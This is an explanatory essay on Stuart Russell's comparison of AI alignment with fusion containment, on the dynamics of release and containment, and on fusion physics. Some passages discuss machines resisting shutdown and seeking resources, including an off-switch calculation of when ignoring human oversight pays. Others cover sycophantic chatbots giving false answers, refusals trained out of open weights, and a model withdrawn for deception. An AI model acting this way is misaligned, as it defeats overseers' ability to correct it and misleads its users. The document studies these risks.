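# The nuclear analogy in AI safety and the difficulty of containing powerful technologies

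## What releasing and containing a technology mean

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) compared research on artificial intelligence (AI) with research on nuclear fusion in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org. He wrote that the work of keeping AI in line with human values belongs inside the field itself, just as containment is "an intrinsic part" of fusion research. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford quoted the passage at the time.

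A nuclear analogy is any argument that draws a lesson for AI from nuclear physics, nuclear power, nuclear weapons or their governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that make such arguments. Some take their lesson from wartime secrecy, others from the control of uranium or the safety rules for power plants. The comparison rests on a broader claim that a powerful capability is easier to release than to contain. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "release" and "contain" mean, and people use both words for different things.

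### Fission, chain reactions and fusion

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, one of the uncharged particles found in nuclei, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei. This releases two or three more neutrons and about fifty million times as much energy as burning one carbon atom. The few materials that can sustain a chain of these reactions are called fissile materials. The main ones are uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and plutonium-239, which has to be made in a reactor.

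The extra neutrons make a chain reaction possible, in which each fission sets off further fissions. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that split another nucleus. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out; if k is exactly 1, it runs at a steady rate, as in a power reactor; and if k is above 1, it grows by a factor of k at every step. In a bomb, one step takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second. If k were 2, eighty steps would take about a millionth of a second, and the last step alone would split some 10^24 nuclei, or about half a kilogram of uranium-235.

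Fusion is the joining of light nuclei. Most reactor research uses two heavy forms of hydrogen, which combine into helium. *Plasma Tamed Fusion Power and Theoretical Challenge*, a lecture by Steve Cowley, traces the idea to Arthur Eddington, who argued in 1920, before fission was discovered, that fusion must be happening in the middle of the Sun. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if the fuel is extremely hot, above a hundred million degrees in a reactor, and is held together for long enough, which fusion researchers call confinement. Fusion is not sustained by a chain reaction of neutrons, and fuel that spreads out or touches a wall cools and stops reacting. Fusion engineers therefore have to keep the reaction going, rather than stop it from growing too fast as fission engineers do.

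### Model weights and alignment

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of different strengths. Developers train a network by running enormous numbers of examples through it and adjusting the strengths when the output is wrong. The resulting numbers are called the model weights, and together with the model's code they are enough to run it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, although the largest models still need powerful hardware to run. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model, or it can let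 anyone download them, which makes the model open-weight.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, which is separate from making it capable. In an essay on Edge, Russell wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions", and discussed the well-known example of a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. Such a machine could invent astonishing technology to turn all the matter within reach into paper clips, but the decision to do so would still be stupid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for the relevant intentions to be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and these may conflict.

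### Three kinds of release

Energy release means freeing the energy of a nuclear reaction, in a bomb or a reactor. Engineers contain that energy by physical means, such as neutron-absorbing rods, magnetic fields and thick walls, and by designing the machine so that it tends to stay within its limits. AI has no exact equivalent, but the closest is a running system whose decisions take effect in the world. Containing such a system involves physical measures, such as cutting it off from a network, and alignment, which is containment by design. Russell's comparison is about this kind of release.

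Disclosure makes knowledge public, and people contain knowledge by keeping it secret. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how a handful of governments kept the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb secret until the late 1970s, when the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it. They believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite. A reader who wanted to build a hydrogen bomb would still have needed fissile material, a weapons industry and a working fission bomb to set off the fusion.

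Distribution means handing over a working product, such as a weapon, a machine or a trained model. The main way to contain nuclear weapons is to control the materials, since building one requires uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Several works in Hatz's review propose controlling advanced computer chips in the same way.

An argument about one of these kinds of release may fail for another. Knowledge of how to build the hydrogen bomb spread, but controls on the materials kept working. With AI, the trained model can often spread more easily than the knowledge of how to train it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most openly released frontier models come without their training data or the software that trained them. Someone who downloads one gets a working model but may learn rather little about how to make the next. *Three Lenses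 on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) draws a similar contrast between fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, and AI models, which spread cheaply once the weights or the know-how are out.

This matters for the comparison of chips with uranium, because chips are a bottleneck for anyone training a frontier model but much less of one for anyone copying an existing model. Hatz reports that even proponents of chip controls accept that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine those controls. Distribution matters even when a developer has aligned a model to refuse dangerous requests, because, as Tse and colleagues note, people who hold the weights can train the refusals away.

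Some leaks don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some of the stronger model's capability gets out through ordinary use, even if its owner has published nothing and handed over no weights. A bomb in a guarded store can't leak in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who produced highly capable models using as few as 1,000 examples from leading models.

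### One actor against all the others

Releasing a technology is generally likely to be easier than containing it, because release may take only one actor, while containment requires every capable actor to hold back for as long as the capability stays dangerous.

Suppose that n actors could each release something in a given year, that each does so with probability p, and that they act independently. One actor holds back with probability 1 − p, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one releases is therefore

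1 − (1 − p)^n

If each actor has an independent 1% chance of releasing the technology each year, then nine actors, the number of states that have nuclear weapons, have about an 8.6% chance of at least one release a year. With 1,000 actors, the chance is over 99.99%. For the risk from 1,000 actors to be as low as the risk from nine, each actor's yearly chance of release would have to be about one in 11,000. The risk also grows with time. Over ten years, nine actors have ninety opportunities for a release, and the chance of at least one is about 60%.

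Laws, persuasion and deterrence reduce the result by lowering p. Secrecy and the control of materials reduce it mostly by lowering n, because they keep people from becoming capable. Anything that makes a technology cheaper raises n, which is the worry behind Bostrom's thought experiment about a world where atomic bombs are easy to make.

The formula gives the chance of at least one release, which is most useful for disclosures and for posted files that anyone can copy, because a second release adds little. Each explosion does its own damage, so for explosions the expected number of events, n times p, is more informative. That number is 0.09 a year for the nine actors and ten a year for the thousand.

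The probability p can be above zero even if no actor is malicious or careless, as the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed. In their model, every actor wants the common good and acts only if the initiative seems beneficial. Each actor's estimate of the initiative's value is its true value, V, plus a random error. If V is negative, nobody should act, but a single actor who overestimates it enough will go ahead. The more actors there are, the more the most optimistic one is likely to overestimate V. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the prize.

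If V is −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor mistakenly releases the technology about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does so is almost exactly 50%, and with five it is 58%. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) includes a proof that this chance approaches certainty as the number of actors grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the initiative is so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

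Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each actor be more cautious the more actors there are. When the true value is uncertain, with an average of zero and the same spread as the errors, a lone actor should go ahead on any positive estimate. Two actors should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four for one above 1. A majority vote also works well. Bostrom and colleagues take seriously the objection that history has often gone well because someone acted against the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, and most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. The reverse problem occurs when something needs everyone's agreement and any single actor can block it. Containment can face both problems, because one actor may be enough to release a technology, while a treaty that every capable state must ratify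 gives each of them a veto.

These figures are uncertain because real actors do not decide independently. They read the same papers, have the same scares and watch one another, and Bostrom and colleagues concede in a note that actual agents have overlapping information and different starting beliefs. If the nine actors always decided alike, the yearly chance of release would be 1% rather than 8.6%. If their releases never coincided, it would be 9%, the maximum when p is 1%. For nine actors, the formula can therefore greatly overstate the chance but only slightly understate it. For a thousand, the chance could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending almost entirely on how the actors influence one another.

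They can also change p itself. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that the fission of uranium released more neutrons than it took to trigger it. He saw that an explosive chain reaction might follow and vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom et al. set off the British bomb project. The war gave other physicists with the same secret the same reason to talk at the same time. Rivalry can have this effect without a war if each side expects the other to move first. An agreement that holds can lower p for all its members at once.

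### What to ask of each case

A nuclear case can be useful even where it differs from AI. Hatz argues that we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But the comparison has to focus on relevant differences, and five questions help to find them.

1. What did someone release: energy, knowledge or a working thing?
2. How many actors could have done it? The answer may change within a few years, as knowledge spreads and costs fall.
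3. What did containment cost? Money is the obvious part. Secrecy can also damage trust and deliberation, and a company that keeps its weights private denies outside researchers the chance to study them.
4. Did control come before release or after it? In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 produced guidelines. Control that arrives later has to deal with whatever is already in other people's hands.
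5. Could anyone reverse the release? An operator can shut down a reactor, and a state can dismantle a warhead, but nobody can unpublish a result that others have read. Things that multiply are worse still. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits imported to Australia for the hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Model weights do not breed, but people copy them, and Tse and colleagues treat their release as going in one direction only: a company can open a closed model at any time, and cannot close an open one.

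## Stuart Russell's comparison of AI research with fusion research

Russell made the comparison in an online debate about whether AI was worth fearing. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier started the debate in November 2014 with *The Myth Of AI*, published on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers respond to one another. Lanier (2014) traced the fears then in the news to a mythology that drew more on religion than on engineering. The site's editor invited replies of up to 500 words and received eighteen, including ones from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Russell.

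Most of Russell's reply was about machines with badly chosen goals. Near the end, he used one sentence about fusion to argue that people can hope to keep AI under control if its developers regard control as part of their job. He didn't claim that this would be enough. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which he advised, made a stronger claim. It wrote in its summary, *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), that the new approach "would reliably and practically limit the risk of future catastrophe", as containment supposedly does in fusion.

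### From fusion to nuclear power stations

In slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a talk from about 2015, Russell answered four ways of dismissing the problem. He used the fusion comparison against the last, "You're just Luddites!!" The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and the name now covers anyone hostile to new technology. Russell replied that the aim was to let AI research continue by ensuring good outcomes, so solving the control problem should be "an intrinsic part of the field", as containment is in fusion research. He added that this was common sense, not "Ethics of AI".

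In the same talk, Russell also raised the concern that people with bad aims might use a perfectly obedient AI system. He noted that synthetic biology and nuclear fission raise the same problem, and he wanted strong security and possibly regulation to address it. His comparison with fusion was about controlling the machine rather than its users.

In later slides titled *AI*, Russell turned the answer into a question, asking whether fusion researchers are Luddites if they point out the need for containment. He asked the same about Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, all of whom had voiced worries about intelligent machines. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, in January 2017, he repeated the question and added that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" without needing to add that the bridges won't fall down.

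*Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, a 2015 interview in the journal *Science*, contains a broader version of the comparison. The security company Sophos relayed it in the Sophos News article *Artificial Intelligence expert likens AI dangers to nuclear weapons*. Russell said that the first attraction of nuclear technology had been an inexhaustible supply of energy, and he saw "a reasonable analogy between unlimited amounts of energy and unlimited amounts of intelligence". He added that both appeal to people less once they consider the dangers. In the same interview he also used the fusion comparison, which is about how researchers work rather than what the technologies offer, and urged that students learn to think about human values as fusion researchers think about containment.

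By 2020, Russell was still giving the same answer to the charge of Luddism, but his example was now nuclear power, whose failures can kill people. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast debate, he compared people who worry about AI to a nuclear engineer who worries about a design flaw that could cause a meltdown, whom nobody would call an opponent of electricity. He added that the nuclear industry had paid too little attention to risk and had shrunk by a factor of ten or more because of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. That figure fits the number of new reactors started each year much better than nuclear electricity output, which has grown since 1986. Fortune (2023) reported that he made a similar point in a festival talk, saying it is "not anti-physics" to warn that nuclear power plants could explode without enough care.

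### The argument step by step

The 2014 comment is short and leaves some steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI research aims at machines that make high-quality decisions, which means decisions that do well by a goal people have specified.
2. People don't know how to specify a goal that includes everything they care about.
3. A capable machine will pursue the goal it has, often at the expense of whatever the goal leaves out. It will also tend to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal.
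4. A machine that is capable enough and connected to the world's infrastructure could therefore do irreversible harm.
5. If a technology is valuable only under control, the people developing it should treat control as part of their work, as fusion researchers do.
6. So AI researchers should change the goal of their field from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values.

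Russell supports the third premise by arguing that if a system optimises a function of n variables, but its goal depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a factory controller can set output anywhere up to some limit, and each unit of output makes one unit of waste. Its goal counts only output, but people also care about waste, so y units of output are worth y − y²/40 to them. This value peaks at 10 when y = 20. A controller that can't exceed 20 units does exactly what people want, even though its goal is wrong. One that can reach 40 units produces 40, which reduces the value to zero, and one that can reach 100 reduces it to −150. The flaw in the goal does harm only when the controller is powerful enough to exceed 20 units. It is uncertain how far this holds for real systems. In a later piece for Edge, Russell wrote that researchers didn't yet understand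 how much improvements in decision-making increase the danger of small errors in alignment.

Russell observed in the same piece that AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in treating the goal as something supplied from outside. By that standard, a machine that effectively pursues a disastrous goal is good AI with a bad instruction, and the field is not responsible for the instruction. Russell wants such a machine to count as a failure of AI. He told Quanta Magazine in 2015, in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, that "provably aligned" was a deliberately provocative phrase. He hoped for a proof that a machine that had got the basics of human values right could not be very harmful, even if it misunderstood some details.

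Russell's own research suggests what containment by design might involve. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch because, as he puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Russell proposes a machine whose only objective is to realise human values. It starts out uncertain what those values are and learns about them from human behaviour. Say it is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of costing them 8. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the machine first lets someone who knows the answer decide whether to switch it off, that person will do so in the bad case. The bad case is then worth 0 instead of −8 and the average rises to 6, so the machine has a reason to leave the switch alone.

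That depends on the person judging well. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, regardless of which choice is right, the average becomes 6 − 9.2e, and the machine does better by ignoring the person once e exceeds about 35%. Russell acknowledges human failings in his slides, where he describes people as nasty, irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed. He also told Pinker that a machine might learn to change people's preferences instead of satisfying them.

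### From changing a field to licensing it

In 2014 Russell expected researchers to make the change themselves. In the passage that FHI quoted, he wrote that no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and that such regulation seemed "both infeasible and misdirected" given what AI could do for humanity. He left some room for rules in the talk of about 2015. He answered the objection that nobody can control research by citing the limits that biologists had accepted on their own experiments, and he mentioned a global regulatory framework for AI, "if it's needed".

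By 2023 he clearly thought it was. In the talk that Fortune covered, he told the audience that sandwiches were more regulated than AI systems, and he blamed technology companies for telling governments for decades that regulation stifles innovation. In AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025), he wanted guarantees against mass harm to humans. *The Professor's Paradox* (2025) recounts that he signed an open letter that October for strict controls on the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. In June 2026 he argued in *The Guardian* for a licensing regime. Developers would have to meet minimum safety standards both before building frontier systems and before releasing them, according to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026).

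Someone could consistently support licences for building very large models and oppose licences for basic research, so this is not simply a reversal. But the distinction was easier to draw in 2014, when a university group could do leading work on a modest budget. Researchers now learn much of what they know about frontier systems by building them, so a rule that applies before building also affects research. Russell has also changed his mind about who has to act. In 2014 he asked AI researchers to redefine their work, and he now asks governments to compel companies.

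Russell has also proposed a kind of containment that the fusion comparison did not cover. In an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, summarised in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he said that nobody can contain software once it has been distributed, and suggested that manufacturers build an unremovable security lock into chips. He had proposed a similar idea in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), in which chips would check that software was safe before running it. Such a lock is meant for models that have already been distributed, which a change in AI researchers' attitudes can no longer affect.

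Russell's technical goal has hardly changed. In the ERR interview he still recommended systems that remain uncertain about their objectives. But he has become less optimistic. In late 2025 he thought safe superintelligence was possible but called the path to it long, narrow and difficult, and "not the path we're following". The title of a 2026 article on his views, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, is more pessimistic still. NDTV quoted him as saying that a company head had told him privately that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would make governments regulate.

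### Pinker and the engineers' common sense

Pinker doubts that AI researchers need this advice. In the 2020 debate, he argued that engineers routinely build in safety. They design cars with brakes, steering wheels, mufflers and catalytic converters, not just to go as fast as possible. He said a machine that turned people into test subjects to cure cancer would be a stupid machine built by stupid designers, and that no one would put it in charge of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first. In support, he quoted Russell's own remark that people who build bridges don't talk about building bridges "that don't fall down".

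Pinker takes that remark as a description of how engineers, including AI engineers, already behave. Russell lists it in his slides under the question "Can we change the way AI defines itself?", as an example of a habit that AI researchers haven't yet acquired. The two men agree about the standard but disagree about whether the field meets it. If Pinker is right, Russell's conclusion is already accepted practice, which makes his warning unnecessary but not wrong.

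Russell replied that adding more goals doesn't solve the problem, because many goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures, and a designer who lists a thousand things people care about will have left out a million others. Nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, but plenty of people would object if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He doesn't trust testing either. Intel ran billions of arithmetic examples on its Pentium chip and still missed a flaw. (Russell said the flaw was in multiplication, but it was in division.) An AI system would be far harder to test, because what matters is how the system and the world develop together. He also said that engineers get their safety culture from people who keep asking what happens if the molten sodium meets the water, unlike the communist party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

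Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of the AI community. He still thought that the scenarios were too exotic to help anyone make a system safe, and that exaggerated fears do harm. He supported the second point with Russell's own example, nuclear power. He argued that its catastrophe was that fear kept most countries from building it as France did, even though the deaths at Chernobyl were a fraction of those that fossil fuels cause every day.

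In 2026, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. This partly supports both Russell and Pinker. The company tested the model before release and acted on the result, as Pinker expects engineers to do, but it had also spent a great deal of effort building a system with faults that Pinker thought sensible designers would avoid. Russell's reaction, in The Information, was "I think it's about time".

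### How near the capability was

Others on Edge thought the whole discussion premature. According to Russell, Brooks put the danger centuries away. MIRI's round-up *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* includes Brooks's next contribution to the site, "Mistaking Performance for Competence". Lanier thought that AI as popularly imagined didn't exist. He pointed out that automatic translation relied on examples that companies gathered every day from millions of human translators, and that no algorithm was yet good enough to direct a swarm of killer drones.

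Russell replied with a story from nuclear physics, in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The story shows that an expert's denial can quickly be proved wrong, but it doesn't help predict which denials will be. Fusion power, the technology in Russell's own comparison, has taken far longer than its early researchers hoped. Russell made a better argument in the *Science* interview, where he compared relying on AI's failure to driving straight at a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol. A field that is spending billions to reach a goal can't reasonably excuse its lack of preparation by saying that it may never get there.

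Progress since then has been much faster than Brooks expected, and faster than Russell expected too. In 2015 Russell thought superintelligence was probably decades away. In 2020 he was reasonably confident only that it would arrive by the end of the century, and called himself more conservative than most experts. He told Pinker that systems based on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, couldn't read a book and then use it to design a radio telescope. He thought the field would stall without older ideas from AI. Pinker agreed, and complained that digital assistants listed the nearest McDonald's when he asked for somewhere that wasn't McDonald's. Networks of this type now answer such questions easily, write large programs and do original mathematics. In November 2026 Russell warned that openly downloadable models could, within a year, pose a threat comparable to handing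 weapons to billions of people. That warning is about misuse by humans, which doesn't require superintelligence. Still, hardly anyone can now object to Russell's argument on the ground that there are centuries left to prepare.

Another of Lanier's arguments doesn't depend on dates. If someone finds a way to print cheap assassination drones, he argued, the drones are the problem, and it hardly matters whether teenagers or an algorithm sends them out. He concluded that society should control the devices through which software acts on the physical world. This is sensible for drones, but Russell noted in his talk of about 2015 that an internet connection is enough to have a great effect on humanity, since humans have such an effect with words. A machine that can persuade or hire people doesn't need its own drone, and there is no obvious device to control instead.

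### The robot that cooks the cat

Companies may solve alignment because they want to sell their products. Russell has partly accepted this argument. In the Quanta interview he imagined a household robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and puts the cat in the oven for dinner. His 2017 slides include an imagined headline, "Deranged robot cooks kitty for family dinner". He argued that one or two such incidents would destroy public confidence and nobody would buy the robots, so manufacturers have "a huge economic incentive to get it right". He counted this incentive among his reasons for optimism.

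He was less sure that it would carry over to more capable machines. In the same interview, he asked whether smarter systems will behave well if simple ones do, or whether they will need much better goals, and said he didn't know. The factory controller shows why the question matters, since customers wouldn't complain about the version that stops at 20 units. A manufacturer can learn from sales about errors that show up early and do limited damage, but not much about an error that stays hidden until the machine is powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

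Market pressure also makes a product safer only when the harm falls on its buyers. Pinker's example of the car shows this limit too, because drivers want brakes for their own sake, but American carmakers fitted catalytic converters in the 1970s to meet federal limits on pollution. In the debate, Russell borrowed an idea from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who compares a corporation to an algorithm that maximises profit. On this view, the fossil fuel industry has pursued a badly designed objective for a century, and people who saw the problem failed to stop it. Markets can even reward misalignment, because customers won't return a product that pleases them. Russell said in the ERR interview that chatbots learn to please their users and may give people the answer they want to hear even when it's false.

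Competition adds to the difficulty. Russell has said that almost all the leading company heads admit the risk and privately say they wish they could stop. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports his view that the companies are gambling recklessly with humanity's future. In the British newspaper The New World, he complains that investment goes into superhuman capability but not into human control of it. The cat example shows that companies have good reason to make household products behave, and it explains why chatbots are as well-mannered as they are, but it leaves open what happens with systems whose mistakes harm other people or come too late to correct.

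### When confinement fails

Fusion is an awkward example because the reaction stops when containment fails. In a fusion reactor, what Russell calls containment is mostly confinement of the hot fuel, or plasma. The technology site Slashdot, in an item about the AI company DeepMind's work on controlling plasma, calls this confinement the key to unlocking fusion's potential. A sudden loss of confinement can still damage the machine, and a working reactor would contain some radioactive material.

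This supports one part of Russell's argument well. Nobody gets useful energy from an unconfined plasma, so fusion researchers can't leave confinement for specialists to add later. A household robot that ignores what its owners want is also of little use, and Russell wrote in 2014 that practical needs would force researchers to work on alignment even for fairly unintelligent machines.

The fusion comparison does not support the claim that failure would be catastrophic. A fusion reactor that loses control of its plasma can no longer do much harm, whereas a misaligned machine keeps its abilities and, if Russell is right that machines will protect themselves and seek resources, will try to gain more. Russell needs his reasoning about goals and optimisation to establish the danger. CSER's summary credited the fusion-like approach with reliably limiting the risk of catastrophe, which the comparison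 does not show.

It also affects how much AI researchers can learn from fusion researchers. Fusion researchers never had to be especially responsible to take confinement seriously, because their machines don't work without it. But an AI company can make money for years from a model it only partly controls. So AI researchers would have to choose to take control seriously, or someone would have to make them.

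Russell's later example, nuclear power stations, fits the claim about catastrophe much better, and it also fits his later politics. A fission reactor can generate electricity without a strong containment building, and the reactors at Chernobyl ran for years without a full one. Someone has to decide to pay for containment, and a regulator may have to insist on it. Fusion has its own catastrophic form, the hydrogen bomb, but engineers have to build one on purpose, and a failing fusion reactor cannot turn into one.

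## Fusion bombs in 1952 and controlled fusion seventy years later

Fusion is the nuclear technology that best fits the claim that a capability is easier to release than to contain. On 1 November 1952, the United States set off the first full-scale thermonuclear explosion, Ivy Mike, at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific. It released about as much energy as 10.4 million tons of TNT, more than half of it from fission, and destroyed the island where it took place. On 5 December 2022, an American laboratory became the first to get more energy out of a controlled fusion reaction than it had delivered to the fuel target, but nobody has yet built a fusion power plant.

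Peaceful fusion research began before the test. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power* dates the two main designs for magnetic fusion machines to 1951. Lyman Spitzer began work on the stellarator at Princeton, and the Soviet physicists Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm designed the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber. Sakharov was also working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb at the time. Both countries linked their fusion research to weapons and kept it secret until the 1958 Atoms for Peace conference in Geneva. By then, physicists on both sides had found that hot fuel escaped from their magnetic fields much faster than they had hoped.

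### Holding fuel for an instant

A fusion bomb and a fusion power plant both have to confine hot fuel, but the bomb has to do so only for an instant. Inertia holds the fuel together long enough for a good deal of it to fuse. The bomb has to work only once, so it can destroy itself. Its designers could also use a fission bomb to heat the fuel, and they did not have to convert the energy into electricity.

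A fusion power plant has to run for years, either repeating the reaction many times a second or keeping it going, and the machine has to survive sudden losses of confinement. Deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse most readily, release neutrons with about seven times the energy of those from fission, and these neutrons damage the machine's structure. Tritium is rare in nature, so the plant also has to make its own by surrounding the fuel with a blanket of lithium about a metre thick.

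Engineers have two main ways of confining the fuel. Magnetic confinement uses strong fields to keep a very thin plasma, or electrically charged gas, away from the walls. Inertial confinement uses lasers or other drivers to crush a tiny pellet, which fuses before it flies apart. Inertial confinement works on the same principle as the bomb, but with explosions small enough for a building to withstand.

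### The Lawson criterion

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how good the confinement has to be, in a report that stayed secret until 1957. His argument starts from a balance between heating and loss. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) retrace and extend it in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

When a deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus, a neutron carries off four-fifths of the energy and escapes. The rest goes to a helium nucleus, which has an electric charge, so a magnetic field can hold it in the plasma, where it heats the remaining fuel. Meanwhile the plasma loses heat by radiation and by leakage. Physicists describe the leakage by the energy confinement time, τ, which is the time the plasma would take to leak as much heat as it contains. If n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre and T is the temperature, the plasma can keep itself hot when

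(n²/4) × R × E ≥ 3nT/τ + C × n² × √T

The left side is the heating. R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. On the right are the leakage and the radiation, with C a constant. Heating and radiation both grow with the square of the density, but leakage grows only in proportion to it. Dividing by n² and rearranging gives

n × T × τ ≥ 3T² / (R × E/4 − C × √T)

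The left side is now the triple product of density (n), temperature and confinement time (τ), and the right side depends only on temperature. Physicists now use "Lawson criterion" to mean the temperature and the value of n × τ at which a plasma heats itself fast enough to make up for all its losses, a state they call ignition.

Physicists give the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), each equal to about 11.6 million degrees. For deuterium and tritium, the triple product needed for ignition is lowest at about 14 keV, or 160 million degrees, where it is 2.9 × 10^21 keV seconds per cubic metre. Producing as much fusion power as the fuel absorbs from outside requires only 4.6 × 10^20. Below 4.3 keV, the fuel radiates heat faster than fusion can supply it, so it could not ignite even with perfect confinement.

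At 14 keV, a plasma with 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, needs a confinement time of about two seconds. Fuel a hundred billion times denser needs about twenty trillionths of a second, though real laser experiments need roughly three times the ideal value. Density and confinement time can therefore compensate for each other, but temperature can't compensate for either.

### The rise of the triple product

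*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles results from dozens of machines. The table compares some of these results with the ignition minimum of 2.9 × 10^21.

| Machine | Year | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, Britain | 1957 | 9.0 × 10^14 | 3.2 million times too low |
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.0 × 10^16 | 145,000 times too low |
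| PLT, United States | 1976 | 3.2 × 10^18 | 900 times too low |
| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 24 times too low |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 7.9 × 10^20 | 3.7 times too low |
| ITER, France (projected) | 2039 | 7.4 × 10^21 | 2.6 times above |

The product rose almost 900,000-fold in the 38 years from ZETA to TFTR, doubling about every two years. Thirty years later, TFTR's result was still the record for a tokamak.

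The last column is only a rough guide, because the minimum assumes a pure, uniform plasma at the best temperature. TFTR set its record at 43 keV, much hotter than necessary. In 1997 the European machine JET had a lower triple product but released 64% as much energy as its heating systems supplied, compared with 27% for TFTR. A machine at Sandia National Laboratories has since exceeded a triple product of 10^21, but at only 2.6 keV, which is too cool for the figure to mean much. The triple product stops being useful for laser fusion after ignition, because fuel that burns better also flies apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu therefore judge the best laser shots by energy gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the target.

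### The laser shot of December 2022

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, which aims 192 laser beams at a target a few millimetres across, achieved the first gain above 1 in December 2022. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, a gain of about 1.5. But the facility drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to fire the lasers, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used.

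NIF's best shot since then was on 7 April 2025. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility, reports that the shot released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13. That is enough heat to bring about 25 litres of water to the boil. A power station producing a gigawatt of heat would need 116 such shots every second. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power will need a gain of at least about 100 from laser fusion and about 20 from magnetic fusion.

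The shots also damage the machine, which, unlike a bomb, has to survive them. The laboratory temporarily lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it refurbished worn optical modules, and it is hardening other equipment against radiation. NIF's main purpose is weapons research. In October 2025 its staff used a fusion shot to test whether plutonium from warheads would survive the neutrons of a nuclear encounter.

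### Where ITER and the companies stand

The European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building ITER, a tokamak, in southern France. Workers lowered the seventh of the reactor's nine sections into place on 25 and 26 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The other two should follow by the second quarter of 2027. Workers then have to align the sections and weld them into one sealed chamber.

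ITER is about six months ahead of the schedule it adopted in 2024, but that schedule was a long postponement. The partners originally meant to begin experiments in 2018. They now plan to start research in 2034 and to use deuterium and tritium from 2039. The reactor should then produce 500 megawatts of heat from 50 megawatts of heating, for at least 400 seconds at a time. It will not generate electricity.

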